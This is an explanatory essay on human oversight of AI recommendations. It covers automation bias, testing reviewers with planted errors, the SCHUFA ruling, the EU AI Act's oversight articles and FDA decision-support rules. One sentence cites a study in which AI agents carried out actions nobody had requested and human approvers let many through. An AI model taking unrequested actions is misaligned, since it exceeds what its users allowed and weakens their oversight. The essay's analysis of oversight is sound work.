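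The employee who accepted Model B after four seconds could easily end up in this position. Suppose he gets 60 recommendations a day, nearly all of them sensible, and his manager expects him to clear them before lunch. When the missed penalty clause costs the firm money, the log will show that he approved the model. But someone would have to look at the other 59 entries for that day to see how little time he had.

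The employee could also use the same log to defend himself. It might show that his colleagues take four seconds too, or that his screen never displayed Model A's higher chance of success. This would help only if the tool saves what he saw as well as what he clicked, and if he has access to the record. A log of only names and clicks would mostly provide evidence against employees.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, objects more broadly that people generally can't do what human oversight policies expect of them, so these policies give a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes his proposal to move from human to institutional oversight. An institution would have to justify and evaluate an AI system, and the system would then need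 democratic review and approval.

Democratic approval suits a welfare agency better than a small firm choosing software for contracts, but the owner could adopt the rest of the idea. She should have evidence that her employee's approval catches mistakes before she relies on it. She could tell him that she will sometimes test him, then mix 20 recommendations she knows are wrong into his normal work over a few months, stopping any he accepts before they take effect. If he catches three, his approval removes only about 15% of the tool's errors, and it would be unfair to treat him as the firm's safeguard. If he catches 16, he is stopping most of the errors and can reasonably share responsibility for those he misses.

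The effect on oversight might be disappointing, since people in Yan's study who had to approve every step still let through many actions nobody had requested.

The objection is much weaker against reviews based on scores. In the earlier example, staff spend 50 hours a month reading 100 pieces of finished work for half an hour each. If they spent the same 50 hours approving all 1,000 assignments, they would have three minutes for each and have to judge the choice before seeing any result. A lawyer who has half an hour with a finished review can find a clause it missed, so it is fairer to hold him responsible if he doesn't. He still needs the authority to stop the work, or he could find an error and be blamed for it anyway.

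### When advice counts as a decision in law

Three prominent sets of legal rules sometimes treat a score or recommendation as a decision, or set conditions on how people use it. None is likely to apply to a tool that only chooses an AI to review the owner's contract, but they could apply to the chosen AI's work in lending, hiring or medicine.

The best-known case concerns SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans. A lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court calls OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data. It gave her the score and a broad outline of the method, but refused to reveal which factors it had used or how much each counted, because these were trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

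The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), ruled that calculating a score can itself be such a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank gives credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

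The German court had also pointed out that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. Something similar can happen with a router, when the firm that uses a model doesn't know why the router picked it and the company that runs the router isn't responsible for the firm's work.

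Despite this resemblance, the ruling doesn't cover an 82% score for Model B. That score rates a model rather than a person, and choosing a model to review a supply contract doesn't normally have legal or similarly serious effects on anyone whose data the tool processes. The ruling could matter if the owner used the chosen model to score people who wanted to buy from her on credit. If her staff rejected almost everyone with a low score, the model's score might count as the decision even though an employee issued the rejection. Her override records would help show how much the staff decided themselves.

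The EU's AI Act instead bases its main duties on what a system is for. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret and use the output properly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee such systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* states that these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

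Companies don't have to comply with either article yet. In July, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), set new dates. The articles will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by existing EU product safety laws. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether adding a new model to a router's list would count as a significant change.

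A tool that picks a model for contract review is not a high-risk system just because it makes a recommendation. The amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", a role that can make an AI system high-risk. According to its preamble, AI doesn't perform a safety function if its only purpose is something such as assisting users, improving performance or adding convenience. That describes most model pickers. But if a company built a router into a hiring system, the whole system would probably have to meet both articles, including when the router changed which model assessed an applicant.

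One duty in the Act does apply to ordinary tools. According to the same preamble, companies that provide or use AI should help their staff understand it. If the owner's firm were in the EU, this could include teaching employees what "82% confident" refers to.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act focuses on the companies that provide AI systems and so neglects design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. The employee with 60 recommendations to clear before lunch would have too little time to counter automation bias, however often his employer warned him about it.

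The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device. In 2016, Congress exempted certain software that advises health professionals. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that, among other conditions, the software must let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on it for a diagnosis or treatment decision. A tool may therefore escape device regulation partly because doctors can check its advice.

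The FDA relaxed its interpretation in January 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Arnold & Porter note that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". A company could therefore present one option as the only suitable one when a doctor would have wanted to see others.

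A tool that only tells a doctor which AI to use gives no advice about a patient's care, so the exemption wasn't written for it. These rules concern the chosen AI's advice. If that AI recommends a drug, the doctor needs to see the reasons, such as the patient's test results and the relevant treatment guideline. Knowing that Model B wrote the recommendation, or that a router scored Model B at 82%, would not let her check whether the drug is right for the patient.
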